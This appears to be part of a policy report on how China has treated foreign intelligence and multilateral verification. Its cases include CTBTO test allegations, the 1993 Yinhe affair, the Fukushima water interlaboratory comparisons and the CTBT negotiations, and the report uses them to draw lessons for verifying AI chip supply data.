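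China has been less forthcoming with its own data. An American compliance report quoted in The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* accuses China of "frequently blocking the flow of data" from the network's stations on Chinese soil. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (2026) also says Beijing restricted this data. SWP complains that Beijing has offered no convincing alternative explanation of the 2020 signal. Even an innocent government might struggle to explain a tiny tremor from years ago, but Chinese seismologists presumably have recordings made much closer to Lop Nur than those from Kazakhstan, and releasing them would be the obvious way to help.

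In July an opinion piece, China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026), was still describing three decades of "continuous observance" of China's moratorium on testing.

### Private talks and possible site visits

In September the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration had been talking privately with China about its nuclear arsenal and the suspected tests, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). In those talks, China again denied the tests. Govorit Moskva's *WSJ*, a Russian summary of the Journal's story, adds that the two sides were discussing ways to reduce risks and new ways to verify compliance, rather than an arms control treaty.

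In October CNN reported that the United States and China had discussed visiting each other's nuclear facilities, including the US Energy Department's national laboratories. Atwood and Winkie (2026) describe the Trump administration as pushing for the visits in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. CNN's source believed that China had raised the idea first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), and both accounts could be true. Sputnik's Chinese-language service reported that Mao said on 9 October that the reports did not match the facts. Mao did not explain which part was wrong.

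If China did propose the visits, it wanted to address the suspicion directly with Washington, on reciprocal terms, rather than through Vienna. That would be a notable change, because China had declined the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to the American test site in Nevada. It would also suggest that Chinese officials want something in return for access, which an inspectorate that used Dutch files only to investigate Chinese plants would not offer.

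### The Yinhe, 1993

The best-known case of American intelligence falsely accusing China began in July 1993, when US officials told Beijing that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was bound for Iran with two chemicals that could be used to make chemical weapons. China investigated and replied that the chemicals were not on board. American warships and aircraft followed the ship, ports in the region refused to let it in, and it waited at sea for about three weeks.

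China eventually agreed to an inspection at Dammam in Saudi Arabia. Saudi officials, advised by American experts, searched the containers with Chinese representatives present and found neither chemical. All three sides signed the report. On 4 September the Chinese foreign ministry announced the result and demanded a public apology and compensation. The US government refused to apologise, arguing it had acted in good faith on its intelligence.

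China accepted an inspection in Saudi Arabia, with Americans taking part, even though the Saudis depended on the United States for their defence and had hosted the American-led coalition in the Gulf War two years earlier. Chinese representatives could watch every container being opened, and that mattered more than the inspectors' politics. The same arrangement would be a good model for handling the Dutch file if the disputed address were a warehouse and Beijing knew it was empty.

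That last condition matters because China was confident of what the inspectors would find. Its consent is much weaker evidence of how it would respond if it had something to hide, or if officials in Beijing were unsure what a company had done.

The affair also gave Chinese officials a lasting reason to doubt American tips, because the Americans had been certain enough to stop a ship on the high seas and were wrong. If a similar tip led a Dutch official to open a file, Beijing would want to know that before deciding how much the file added to the tip.

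### Joint accusations of hacking

In July 2021 the United States and many of its allies accused China of malicious hacking, including a breach of Microsoft's Exchange email software that affected organisations around the world. The accusations varied in strength. The United States and Britain blamed hackers linked to the Chinese state, the European Union said the hacking came from Chinese territory, and NATO only acknowledged statements by some of its members. Japan supported the United States and also assessed that the Chinese government was very probably behind one of the hacking groups.

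A careful reader might have inferred from these differences which governments had looked at evidence of their own, but China's foreign ministry ignored the differences. Its spokesman, Zhao Lijian, replied the next day that the United States had "ganged up with its allies" to make groundless accusations. He argued that hackers are hard to trace, and that the technical details the Americans had released did not form a complete chain of evidence.

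China therefore treated a long list of signatories as one American accusation. That would have been reasonable if the allies had only endorsed American findings, because their signatures would have added no independent evidence. But China treated governments that might have investigated for themselves the same way. It had no means of telling the two groups apart and showed no obvious wish to do so.

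In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, signed an American-led advisory about Chinese hackers who had broken into telecommunications networks, a campaign often called Salt Typhoon. The two Dutch intelligence services announced that they had confirmed parts of the American findings with their own intelligence. Beijing had no way to check this claim of independent confirmation because the services did not publish the intelligence, whereas it could at least check a supplier's sales record.

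Whom China blames also seems to depend on who signs the report. When Dutch agencies acted alone in warning about Chinese hacking in 2026, the Chinese embassy in The Hague accused the Dutch of bias. When allies joined Washington in accusing China in 2021, Zhao blamed Washington for organising them. If the Dutch want Beijing to treat a file as Dutch evidence, they should probably send it without American co-signatories.

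### Nord Stream

China was not a suspect in the explosions that damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines in the Baltic Sea in September 2022, but Russia suspected the United States. The investigators were Germany, Denmark and Sweden, all American allies or soon to be. The case roughly parallels that of an undeclared plant in the United States, because American allies would again hold the evidence.

China wanted an international investigation of the Nord Stream explosions rather than leaving the matter to national investigators. In February 2023 its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that the UN could play an active part in such an investigation. When the American journalist Seymour Hersh claimed that US divers had planted the explosives, the Chinese foreign ministry demanded an explanation from Washington. In March China voted for a Russian resolution to create an international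 commission of inquiry. Only Russia, China and Brazil supported it. The other twelve members abstained, many arguing that the national investigations should finish first.

China may have voted this way because it believes in multilateral inquiries. But the vote also helped Russia and embarrassed the United States, so we cannot tell from the vote which motive mattered.

A later disclosure shows why China might worry about where evidence is held. In June 2023 the Dutch broadcaster NOS reported that Dutch military intelligence had warned the CIA of a Ukrainian plan to attack the Nord Stream pipelines, months before the explosions. The Dutch had apparently discovered the plan themselves and told Washington, while the Security Council's other members learned of it from journalists a year later. Intelligence services routinely share such warnings, and the report pointed towards Ukraine, not the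 United States. But a Chinese official who wanted Dutch evidence about an American plant would have to assume that Washington would see it first.

### The UN panel on North Korea and the team that replaced it

From 2009 to 2024 a UN panel of experts investigated violations of the sanctions on North Korea. It included members from China, Russia, the United States and Japan, and used information from governments as well as its own enquiries. It is probably the closest example so far of an inspectorate handling allied intelligence with a Chinese expert among its members.

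In May 2011 the panel reported that North Korea and Iran appeared to be exchanging missile technology through a third country, which diplomats identified to journalists as China. The Chinese expert did not sign the report, and China held up its publication. Jiang Yu, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said the report did not represent the position of the Security Council or its sanctions committee, which was formally correct because the panel only advised them.

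Beijing distanced itself from an unwelcome finding even though a Chinese expert had been able to see the evidence and argue about the draft. Having an expert on the panel did not guarantee that China would accept its findings, but it did give China an alternative to attacking the whole panel. The panel continued to work, and to report on suspicious ships in Chinese waters, for another thirteen years.

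Russia ended the panel with a veto in March 2024. China abstained, though it had supported Russia's argument that the sanctions should have a time limit. That October eleven states, including the Netherlands and Japan, set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). The other members are the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Release of the First Report of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*, 2025). In a joint statement, the MSMT (2025) said its first report combined information from its members and from open-source research groups.

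The team is a worse forum for China because no Chinese expert can object to a draft and all eleven governments behind it are close to the United States. It has no UN authority, so China can dismiss its reports more easily than the old panel's, but other governments may still read and believe them. The eleven governments have offered to return to the old panel if the Security Council restores it in full.

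The same could happen to supplier data. If China refused to let an inspectorate use Dutch and Japanese records, or helped to close the inspectorate down, the allies could still analyse the records together without China. Beijing might therefore prefer to take part, even if it expected to dislike some of the findings.

### Findings against China

The panel's 2011 report was a multilateral finding against China's interest, and China rejected it. Three other cases give a better idea of when China might respond differently.

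China complied with a ruling against it in a trade dispute over rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. In 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that China was illegally restricting exports. China contested the complaint, lost in 2014, and lost again on appeal. Its commerce ministry expressed regret over the ruling. China then abolished its export quotas at the start of 2015 and its export duties that May, but kept export licences and reformed its domestic tax on the metals.

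The accusers were therefore the United States, Japan and the European Union, which includes the Netherlands, and China still carried out most of what the ruling required. Several things made this easier. China had accepted the procedure when it joined the WTO in 2001 and was using it to bring its own cases against the United States. The central evidence was China's own published regulations, so nobody had to trust American intelligence. By losing, China gave up some control over a market but no military secrets. Under an AI agreement, both sides could also accept a procedure in advance and use it to accuse each other, but an undeclared chip plant would not be public in the way an export quota is.

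China refused to take part in the South China Sea arbitration, which the Philippines brought under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A tribunal in The Hague ruled largely in the Philippines' favour in July 2016, and China called the award null and void. Chinese officials also objected that four of the tribunal's five members had been appointed by Shunji Yanai, a Japanese judge who was then president of the Law of the Sea tribunal in Hamburg. An inspectorate should expect the same scrutiny of its staff. If a Japanese director chose the analysts for a Chinese case, Beijing could object to the choice before they had examined any evidence.

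China relied on a World Health Organization (WHO) study of the origins of Covid-19 but rejected the WHO's plan for a second phase. In January 2021 the US State Department said it had reason to believe that researchers at a laboratory in Wuhan had fallen ill before the first known cases of the disease. A joint team of 17 Chinese and 17 foreign experts then carried out the WHO study in Wuhan and judged a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". China cited that conclusion for years. But the WHO's head thought the team had dismissed the laboratory theory too soon, and in July 2021 he proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories. Zeng Yixin, a Chinese deputy health minister, rejected the plan, saying it showed arrogance towards science.

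### The cases compared

| Case | Who supplied the information | Who analysed it | Did China take part? | Whom the result favoured | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Yinhe*, 1993 | US intelligence | Saudi officials, with American advisers | Yes | China | Publicised the result and demanded an apology |
| North Korea panel, 2011 | Governments and the panel itself | UN experts | Yes, with one expert | China's critics | Delayed the report and denied that it spoke for the Council |
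| Rare earths, 2012–15 | US, EU and Japan, citing Chinese rules | WTO panel and appeal body | Yes, as defendant | The accusers | Expressed regret and mostly complied |
| South China Sea, 2016 | The Philippines | Arbitral tribunal | No, it refused | The Philippines | Declared the award void |
| Covid-19 origins, 2021 | Mostly Chinese institutions | Joint Chinese and foreign team | Yes | China | Cited the study, then refused the second phase |
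| Exchange hack, 2021 | US and allied agencies, Microsoft | Mostly the same agencies | No | The accusers | Rejected the charge and blamed Washington |
| Nord Stream, 2023 | Germany, Denmark and Sweden | The same governments | No | Nobody yet | Voted for an international inquiry |
| Nuclear test, 6 February 2026 | CTBTO stations | CTBTO staff | Only as a member state | China, apparently | Cited the finding as proof |
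| Nuclear test, 17 February 2026 | CTBTO stations | CTBTO staff | Only as a member state | Nobody | Denied the charge without mentioning the finding |

This record is weak evidence that China trusts multilateral bodies more than American allies, because the cases in which it supported those bodies all suited China or Russia. It preferred a UN inquiry to a German one over Nord Stream, and cited the CTBTO against Washington. At China's invitation, officials from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons also inspected the disposal of weapons that Japan had abandoned there, in a visit that ended on 5 September 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 7, 2026* (2026). But China rejected unwelcome results from multilateral bodies on North Korea and the South China Sea, and refused to continue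 with the WHO after another.

A more cynical reading is that China cites whichever body clears it or its partners. This fits nearly every row, including the *Yinhe*, where the government of an American partner cleared China. The rare earths case is the clear exception. Such behavior also wouldn't set China much apart, since most governments quote the findings they like. The United States, for example, rejected a 1986 ruling by the International Court of Justice that it had broken international law in Nicaragua.

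The cynical reading is probably right about China's public statements, but these are poor evidence of what its officials privately believe. They may have thought Floyd's second statement was fair. They may also have believed the WHO's first study for good scientific reasons and found it convenient. Cases in which China was accused are especially weak evidence, because its leaders usually knew more about what had happened than the investigators did.

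The record also includes few cases in which China had to rely on others' evidence about a third party. Nord Stream is the best example, but no UN inquiry followed, so China never had to decide whether to believe its findings. The Fukushima water dispute, in which Chinese laboratories tested samples from Japan, is more informative about whether China would accept such evidence.

An inspectorate may learn more from how China's responses to unwelcome findings differed than from the fact that it disliked them. China complied where it had agreed to the procedure beforehand and could use the same procedure against others. It stayed silent when the CTBTO's finding was inconclusive, and openly attacked the South China Sea tribunal, whose authority over the dispute it had never accepted. Many findings based on supplier data would be inconclusive, because a delivery address or a machine count rarely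 proves what a plant is making. China might well leave such findings unanswered while continuing to work with the inspectorate, as it has with the CTBTO.

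## The Fukushima water tests: Chinese laboratories check Japanese data

In the dispute over water from Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, a US ally held the data, an international agency acted as intermediary between Japan and China, and Chinese scientists measured samples in their own laboratories. No other case comes as close to a trial of joint analysis. In this case China was the suspicious party, so the dispute is more like China suspecting the United States of having an undeclared chip plant than the reverse.

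### The ban of August 2023

After an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011, three reactors at the plant melted down, and the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), has had to cool the damaged fuel with water ever since. A treatment system called ALPS removes most of the radioactive substances from this water. It cannot remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, because it is part of the water molecules. TEPCO stored the treated water in tanks for years. Japan then decided to dilute it with seawater and release it gradually over several decades.

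The IAEA reviewed the plan for two years before the release and found in July 2023 that it met international safety standards and would have a negligible radiological effect on people and the environment. Chinese officials rejected this as proof of safety, complaining that the agency had relied on data and samples from Japan. Liu Senlin, a Chinese nuclear scientist who had served on the agency's task force, told Chinese state media that the report was hasty and that the experts had limited influence on it.

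TEPCO began the release on 24 August 2023, and China banned all Japanese seafood the same day. China had been buying more than a fifth of Japan's seafood exports, according to The Jakarta Post's *China to suspend imports of Japanese seafood amid diplomatic dispute* (2025).

Two months later, a Chinese laboratory joined an interlaboratory comparison at Fukushima for the first time. In these comparisons, several laboratories separately measure parts of the same sample, and an organiser checks whether their results agree. The IAEA had been running them at Fukushima since 2014, mostly with Japanese laboratories. In the rounds from 2017 to 2020, more than 97 percent of results did not differ significantly, according to South China Morning Post's *China joins mission to test seas, marine life around Japan's Fukushima*.

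China sent scientists but did not accept the arrangement. Foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin said that because the IAEA was acting at Japan's request, the mission "falls short of an international monitoring arrangement". His criticism had some merit as it applied to the sampling. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, Japan collected and prepared the samples in that round while the IAEA and foreign experts observed. Agreement among the laboratories would have shown that Japan could measure a sample correctly, but it would have been weaker evidence that the sample was representative.

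### The 2024 agreement and how the sampling works

China and Japan reached a new arrangement in September 2024. Global Times' *Chinese scientists participate in Fukushima water sampling under IAEA's organization* (2025) gives the Chinese foreign ministry's version. Japan welcomed long-term international monitoring under the IAEA at the key stages of the release, and promised that China and other concerned countries could take their own samples and compare results. China would gradually resume seafood imports.

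The IAEA calls the same arrangement "Additional Measures" and describes it as an extension of its existing programme, run under its own authority. Each side could accept this because Beijing could tell its public that it had won proper international monitoring, and Japan and the IAEA did not have to concede that anything was wrong with the 2023 review.

The teams sample the water in the tanks before dilution, in the shaft and pipe where TEPCO mixes it with seawater, and in the sea nearby, where they also collect fish. If TEPCO understated the radioactivity in a tank, samples of the diluted water would tend to show the error too.

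The IAEA's *"Additional Measures" for Independent Sampling and Analysis* (2025) describes the first round. On 15 October 2024 a team went by boat to a monitoring point about three kilometres northeast of the plant and filled a 400-litre container with surface water. They drew every laboratory's share from the container's four valves, refilling it as needed. Each laboratory got 60 litres for measuring strontium-90 and caesium-137, two radioactive products of nuclear fission, and 2 litres for tritium. The foreign experts could fill their own bottles, and Japanese contractors filled the rest. For each bottle, the team recorded the valve, the order of filling and the laboratory that would receive it.

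Chinese experts who fill their own bottles do not have to trust a Japanese contractor to do it. Someone could still tamper with the large container, but they would have to do it on a boat with foreign experts aboard, and it would probably affect the IAEA's sample as well as China's.

Eight laboratories took part: four in Japan, the IAEA's in Monaco, and one each in South Korea, Switzerland and China. The Chinese laboratory was the Third Institute of Oceanography in Xiamen, which belongs to the Ministry of Natural Resources. Each laboratory sent the IAEA a single figure for each substance it measured, with an estimate of its uncertainty.

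The IAEA combined the figures for each substance into a weighted average, the reference value. It then calculated a zeta score for each laboratory, which is the gap between the laboratory's figure and the reference value divided by the uncertainty of that gap. A score between −3 and 3 counts as agreement. A good laboratory's score would fall outside that range only about three times in a thousand.

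Other Chinese institutes joined later rounds. The China Institute for Radiation Protection measured undiluted water from February 2025 and diluted water from April, according to Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *The IAEA Published Reports on the Analytical Results of Additional Measures* (2025). The IAEA listed the China Institute of Atomic Energy for the undiluted water of June 2025.

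### What the laboratories found

The table gives the first-round results in millibecquerels per litre. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, and a millibecquerel is a thousandth of that.

| Laboratory | Tritium | Strontium-90 | Caesium-137 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, Monaco | 111 | 1.14 | 10.2 |
| Japanese laboratories | 120 to 150 | 0.80 to 0.91 | 10.3 to 11.0 |
| South Korea | 226 | 0.56 | 9.7 |
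| Switzerland | below 1,300 | 1.25 | 11.1 |
| China | 240 | 0.84 | 13.8 |
| Reference value | 154 | 0.89 | 10.9 |
| China's zeta score | 2.6 | −0.4 | 3.7 |

All of these levels are tiny. The World Health Organization's guideline for tritium in drinking water is 10,000 becquerels per litre, about 40,000 times the Chinese figure.

Nineteen of the 20 results that the IAEA could score agreed with the reference values. The exception was China's caesium figure, which was 27 percent too high. The gap was 2.9 millibecquerels, with an uncertainty of about 0.8, which gives the score of 3.7. The IAEA advised the institute to look for the cause, but called the deviation modest and said it did not materially affect confidence in the institute's competence.

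The odd result from Xiamen is reassuring about the laboratory's independence. A laboratory that had copied the Japanese figures would not have ended up 27 percent above them, so the Chinese scientists evidently made their own measurements, whatever went wrong.

The reference value is an average of the participants' results, and about half the participants were Japanese, so Beijing might worry that Japanese laboratories had pulled it down. The caesium results don't support this, since the three Japanese laboratories that measured caesium averaged 10.6 millibecquerels, slightly more than the 10.3 average of the IAEA, South Korea and Switzerland. The tritium results are less clear, because the Chinese and Korean laboratories both reported values well above those of the Japanese laboratories and the IAEA. Both values were within the limits for agreement, and the Korean one was very uncertain,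 but a suspicious reader would want to see whether the pattern recurred in later rounds.

A later comparison does not settle that. 日本時事新聞's *処理水放出後の海水と魚、6か国とIAEAの分析値がほぼ一致 ロシアの1機関はトリチウムで外れ値* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the results for seawater and fish from September 2025, which the IAEA published on 28 October 2026. Ten laboratories took part, and the sampling point was about 500 metres from the plant. The reference value for tritium was 99 millibecquerels per litre. The Chinese laboratory's method was not sensitive enough to give a figure, so it reported less than 200, and the IAEA did not score the result. South Korea similarly reported less than 95.

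Moscow State University reported 3,330 millibecquerels, about 34 times the reference value. Russia had followed China in banning Japanese seafood, so one could suspect a political motive, though a contaminated sample or a faulty method is at least as likely. The IAEA did not have to decide between these explanations to leave the figure out of the average, and it told the university to find the cause before using the method again. The Chinese result was too imprecise to confirm the reference value, but precise enough to rule out the Russian one. A Chinese laboratory therefore in effect supported the Japanese laboratories against a Russian one, although a high number would have strengthened the Chinese government's complaints.

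The fish results were closer together. The team chose flounder at a Fukushima fish market, and a Japanese institute filleted them, blended the flesh and sent frozen portions abroad. Seven laboratories found between 0.308 and 0.355 becquerels of caesium-137 per kilogram. China's figure was 0.341 and the reference value was 0.329, both far below the Japanese food limit of 100. The handling was less independent of Japan than it was for seawater, because the Japanese institute had the fish before the foreign laboratories received them.

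The laboratories also agreed on water from the plant itself. In October 2025 the IAEA published reports on the undiluted and diluted water sampled that February and April. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the reports confirmed that the results from China, France, South Korea, Russia, Switzerland, Japan and the IAEA were consistent. The report on the June 2025 samples, published in April 2026, reached the same conclusion, according to the magazine's *IAEA backs Fukushima discharge*.

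### China's announcement of January 2025

Chinese authorities announced their results before the IAEA published its own. On 22 January 2025, more than three months after the first sampling, they said their institutes had found no abnormal levels of tritium, caesium-137 or strontium-90 (Global Times' *Chinese research institutions complete first independent sampling and analysis of seawater* (2025)). The same article reported that monitoring had so far found no sign that the release had affected marine life in the area.

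China's laboratory had reported more tritium and more caesium than any other laboratory that gave a figure. Chinese officials could have presented the caesium as a warning sign, but they called it normal. They may have been accurately describing a harmless trace. They also knew that the IAEA would eventually publish their figures beside the other laboratories', which would have made an alarming interpretation hard to defend.

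Global Times' *Chinese FM responds to whether to resume Japanese seafood imports* (2025) reports that the next day Mao Ning of the foreign ministry repeated the finding but said that China still firmly opposed the release, that the release lacked legitimacy, and that one test was of limited value. Resuming imports would depend on a series of further results and on measures by Japan to guarantee the safety of its seafood. A law professor told the newspaper that normal levels now could not rule out a problem in five or ten years.

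In April China announced that samples of seawater and marine life taken in February were also normal. Lin Jian, another spokesman, said that one clean test did not guarantee that later ones would be clean, according to Nuclear Engineering International. This would remain true however many tests were clean. Chinese officials had stopped disputing the measurements and were now relying on objections that no test result could answer.

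### The reopening and the second ban

China partly lifted the ban on 29 June 2025. Its customs authority said long-term monitoring had "not shown abnormalities", so it would conditionally resume imports from 37 of Japan's 47 prefectures, according to Fortune's *China partially lifts ban on Japanese seafood imports* (2025). Fukushima and Tokyo were among the ten that stayed banned, and Japanese companies had to register again before they could export.

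The first shipment, of scallops, reached China in early November. On 19 November Beijing told Tokyo that it was suspending imports again (Caixin Global's *China Halts Japanese Seafood Imports Amid Diplomatic Row* (2025)). Unnamed sources told the Japanese news agency Kyodo that China's stated reason was the need for further monitoring of the water. Earlier that month Takaichi had made her remarks about a Chinese attack on Taiwan, and Beijing had demanded that she retract them.

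Monitoring is a poor explanation for the timing of the import halt. Six weeks earlier, the IAEA had published three reports in which Chinese laboratories' results were consistent with those of the other laboratories. Jiji Press' *15 Years On* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the public was so unhappy with Japan that its seafood would have no market in China even if imports resumed, an argument unrelated to radioactivity. Caixin Global, a Chinese outlet, linked the halt to Takaichi's remarks, although its summary also mentions a Chinese complaint that Japan had not supplied adequate food-safety documents.

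The halt was still in force in March 2026, according to Jiji Press, and China does not appear to have lifted it since. Relations have not recovered either. In June, China put new export controls on 40 Japanese companies (ABC News, *China imposes export controls on 40 Japanese entities*, 2026). In August, the head of Japan's national fishing federation said its lost markets had not fully recovered (Xinhua, *Opposition remains on 3rd anniversary of Japan's ocean discharge of nuclear wastewater*, 2026).

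Chinese scientists have nevertheless kept coming to Fukushima. They helped to collect seawater and fish in February 2026 (Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA continues monitoring of Fukushima waters*) and water at the plant in May. In June they again sampled seawater by boat, this time with the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi (Nuclear News' *IAEA's Grossi joins seawater sampling at Fukushima Daiichi* (2026)). China also took part in the twelfth round on 7 October, according to 日本時事新聞. On 27 November the IAEA published its report on the fish collected in February and again found the laboratories' results consistent with its 2023 review (AiSeek's *IAEA Publishes Additional Monitoring Results for ALPS-Treated Water in February 2026* (2026)).

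Beijing has not softened its language in response to the test results. When TEPCO finished its 25th release in November, Xinhua's *Japan's cumulative release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater tops 190,000 tonnes* (2026) still called the water "nuclear-contaminated". By then, three Chinese institutions had taken part in measuring samples of the water or the surrounding sea.

### Confirmed measurements, unchanged policy

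Joint analysis achieved what could reasonably be expected of it. In 2023 Chinese officials objected that the evidence came from Japan. By early 2025 Chinese state institutions had taken their own samples, obtained results broadly in line with Japan's and said so publicly. It was unusual for Beijing to publish findings that helped a country it was accusing. In other disputes it tended to cite findings that suited it and reject or ignore the rest.

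The findings were partly welcome in Beijing, though. China had agreed in principle to reopen its market before sampling began, and it needed a respectable reason to tell its public that the seafood was now acceptable. Da Zhigang, a Chinese scholar of Japan, told Global Times in February 2025 that there were positive signs in the relationship and that the sampling would help clear obstacles to resuming imports. The real test would have been a clean result when Beijing wanted evidence of contamination. The closest case came after November 2025, when Chinese laboratories continued to take part and do not seem to have announced anything alarming that might have justified the halt.

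The measurements were clean in January 2025, in June and in November, while China's policy went from a ban to a partial reopening and back to a ban, so the results cannot explain these changes on their own. Clean results may still have been necessary for the reopening, since Beijing seems unlikely to have reversed a food-safety ban without any tests of its own, but they were not enough to keep the market open.

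China had promised to resume imports gradually, but the published accounts mention no test results that would have obliged it to do so by a certain date or to keep importing afterwards. This left China free to accept every result and still decide for itself how to respond. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if it specified inspections carefully but didn't specify what each side had to do in response to the results.

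China may also prefer the arrangement it negotiated to the older type of comparison, which it had described as falling short. In September 2025 Chinese experts joined the fifth round under the 2024 agreement. The IAEA ran the older type of comparison near the plant in the same two weeks, but the Japanese Environment Ministry's *IAEAの枠組みで実施した海域モニタリング* does not list China among the foreign participants. Another possible explanation is that the Chinese institutes were short of staff.

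### Where the analogy with supplier data fails

Chinese scientists who doubted the caesium figure from October 2024 could collect more seawater, and they have had at least four chances to do so since. TEPCO still had about 1.22 million tonnes of water in its tanks at the end of October 2026, so there will be water to sample for many years. By contrast, a Dutch sales file from 2021 records a single sale, which can't be repeated if Beijing doubts the record. An intelligence tip is usually even harder to check, because checking it may mean revealing an informant or a surveillance method.

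Sharing a document among laboratories would not help in the same way. Laboratories that measure separate bottles from one container could each make different mistakes, so their agreement is evidence that the result is right. But if a delivery note gives a false address, every analyst who reads a copy will find the same false address. The doubt about a supplier's record is mostly about where it came from and what other records the supplier had. Interlaboratory comparison is good at catching measurement errors, so it would be better suited to the physical chips and machines behind the records.

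Even with water, China has to trust much of the data without checking it. Foreign experts have sampled water at the plant in eight of the twelve rounds, but TEPCO has made 25 releases, so Chinese laboratories cannot have tested most of the batches. TEPCO also knows in advance when the visitors are coming. Between visits, Beijing depends on the IAEA, which has a laboratory at the plant and checked the tritium level in each of the first 20 batches, according to Nuclear Engineering International. An inspectorate working from Dutch files would have a similar gap in its checks, and a larger one if the Dutch chose which files to send.

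Japan also risked unusually little by letting Chinese scientists in. Seawater contains no trade secrets, unlike ASML's service logs or TSMC's wafer counts. Japan was confident of what the scientists would find, and it wanted to sell fish. By contrast, an American chipmaker with an undeclared plant would have a strong reason to keep inspectors away.

The tests were also slow. The IAEA took about seven months to publish the first comparison and more than thirteen months to publish the one for samples from September 2025. The delay did little harm because caesium-137 takes about thirty years to lose half its radioactivity. A similar delay would matter more in tracking AI chips, since a smuggled shipment could change hands several times in thirteen months.

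## Chinese positions on intelligence and outside verification

In the 1990s, Chinese diplomats argued for more than two years over whether one country's intelligence should be enough to start an international inspection. Their arguments are the fullest official account of China's objections to other countries' evidence.

### The test-ban talks

Negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, meeting in Geneva between 1994 and 1996, disagreed about national technical means, which are a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites and seismic stations. At the time, they were planning the shared network of stations that the CTBTO now runs. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) puts the United States at one extreme of this dispute and China and Pakistan at the other.

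Washington wanted any kind of national information to count. Stephen Ledogar, the American ambassador, later told Johnson that his instructions covered even intercepted communications and human informants. The Americans often argued that a multilateral system could not be enough by itself, citing Iraq, which had secretly worked on nuclear weapons while accepting international inspections.

In September 1995 China's chief negotiator, Sha Zukang, told the conference that national technical means should not be part of the monitoring system or grounds for an inspection. He also ruled out "any other information", a vaguer term that some delegations were using to allow intelligence.

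Sha called national technical means "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective". He argued that a state could use them within its own sovereignty, but not to gain an advantage outside it. He complained of a country that had appointed itself the "world police", and Chinese officials alluded several times to the *Yinhe*, the ship that American intelligence had wrongly accused in 1993. With China's encouragement, developing countries also complained that only a few privileged states owned such tools and could use them against whomever they chose.

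China's proposals suggest that it objected less to satellite data than to American ownership of the satellites. It wanted the monitoring system to own satellites, along with about 60 ground sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. Most delegations thought satellites would cost far too much. One estimate was $2.7 billion for 18 of them. China replied that sensors on 45 planned commercial satellites would be enough and would cost about $50 million. Only Pakistan supported the satellite plan, and the conference dropped it.

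China also had less principled reasons to be difficult. It was still testing nuclear weapons during the talks, and a Chinese participant, Colonel Zou Yunhua, later acknowledged that China had wanted "at least a few more tests". Johnson calls China's stand on national technical means a textbook case of hostage-taking, in which a delegation blocks one issue to gain leverage. China's complaints about American intelligence also don't show that the intelligence was wrong. India made similar complaints, including about leaked reports in late 1995 that it was preparing a nuclear test, and those reports were accurate.

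Other countries shared China's fear of intrusive inspections. Israel wanted to keep inspectors away from its nuclear site at Dimona and took a position close to China's. The United States demanded "anytime, anywhere" inspections in the chemical weapons talks in 1984, then retreated from its proposal after the Soviet Union accepted the idea.

### What China accepted in 1996

Other delegations proposed compromises. France suggested that an inspection based on data from the shared network should go ahead unless the treaty's Executive Council voted to stop it, while one based on national information should need a vote in favour. South Africa wanted the new organisation to evaluate national data itself. Iran, which had been among the firmest opponents of using intelligence, proposed that only data from the shared network could trigger an inspection, but that the organisation's staff could consider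 other information as a supplement.

The final wording came from Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks. It lets a state base an inspection request on data from the shared network, on relevant technical information from its own national means, or on both. The state must have obtained the national information consistently with generally recognised principles of international law, a condition that delegates understood to exclude espionage. Ramaker also stated for the record that verification would rely on objective information and fully respect sovereignty.

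China therefore lost the argument about which evidence could support an inspection request, but it won a higher threshold for approving one. Ramaker's draft let a simple majority of the 51-member Executive Council approve an inspection. Sha told the conference that this was a make-or-break issue and that China could not sign a treaty with this rule. He first wanted two thirds, or 34 votes, then offered three fifths after checking that Britain, France and Russia would accept it. The United States agreed to 30 votes, and this was the only substantive change to Ramaker's text of 28 June.

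The treaty gives North America and Western Europe 10 seats on the council, Eastern Europe 7, and East Asia and the Pacific 8. If all of these members voted for an inspection, including China's neighbours, they would have 25 votes. They would need one more vote from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia for a simple majority, but five more to reach the 30 that the final rule requires. According to Johnson, Beijing calculated that 30 votes was the lowest threshold that would prevent the United States and its allies from forcing an inspection without evidence that could persuade other members.

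This is probably the most useful precedent for supplier data in the negotiating record. China signed a treaty that lets American intelligence start the process, but only after the terms required the accuser to convince governments beyond its own allies. Ramaker, the chair who wrote the compromise, also came from an American ally, but Sha judged his drafts by their contents and rejected one that the American delegation had seen in advance.

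After the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996, Sha complained that it put national technical means on a par with data from the shared network, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre. When China signed, it declared that it firmly opposed any abuse of verification rights, including the use of espionage or human intelligence to infringe its sovereignty. CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a summary of Zou's 1998 account, lists the possible abuse of inspections as one of two issues on which China held out to the end. It adds that China was not entirely satisfied but thought the treaty was balanced on the whole.

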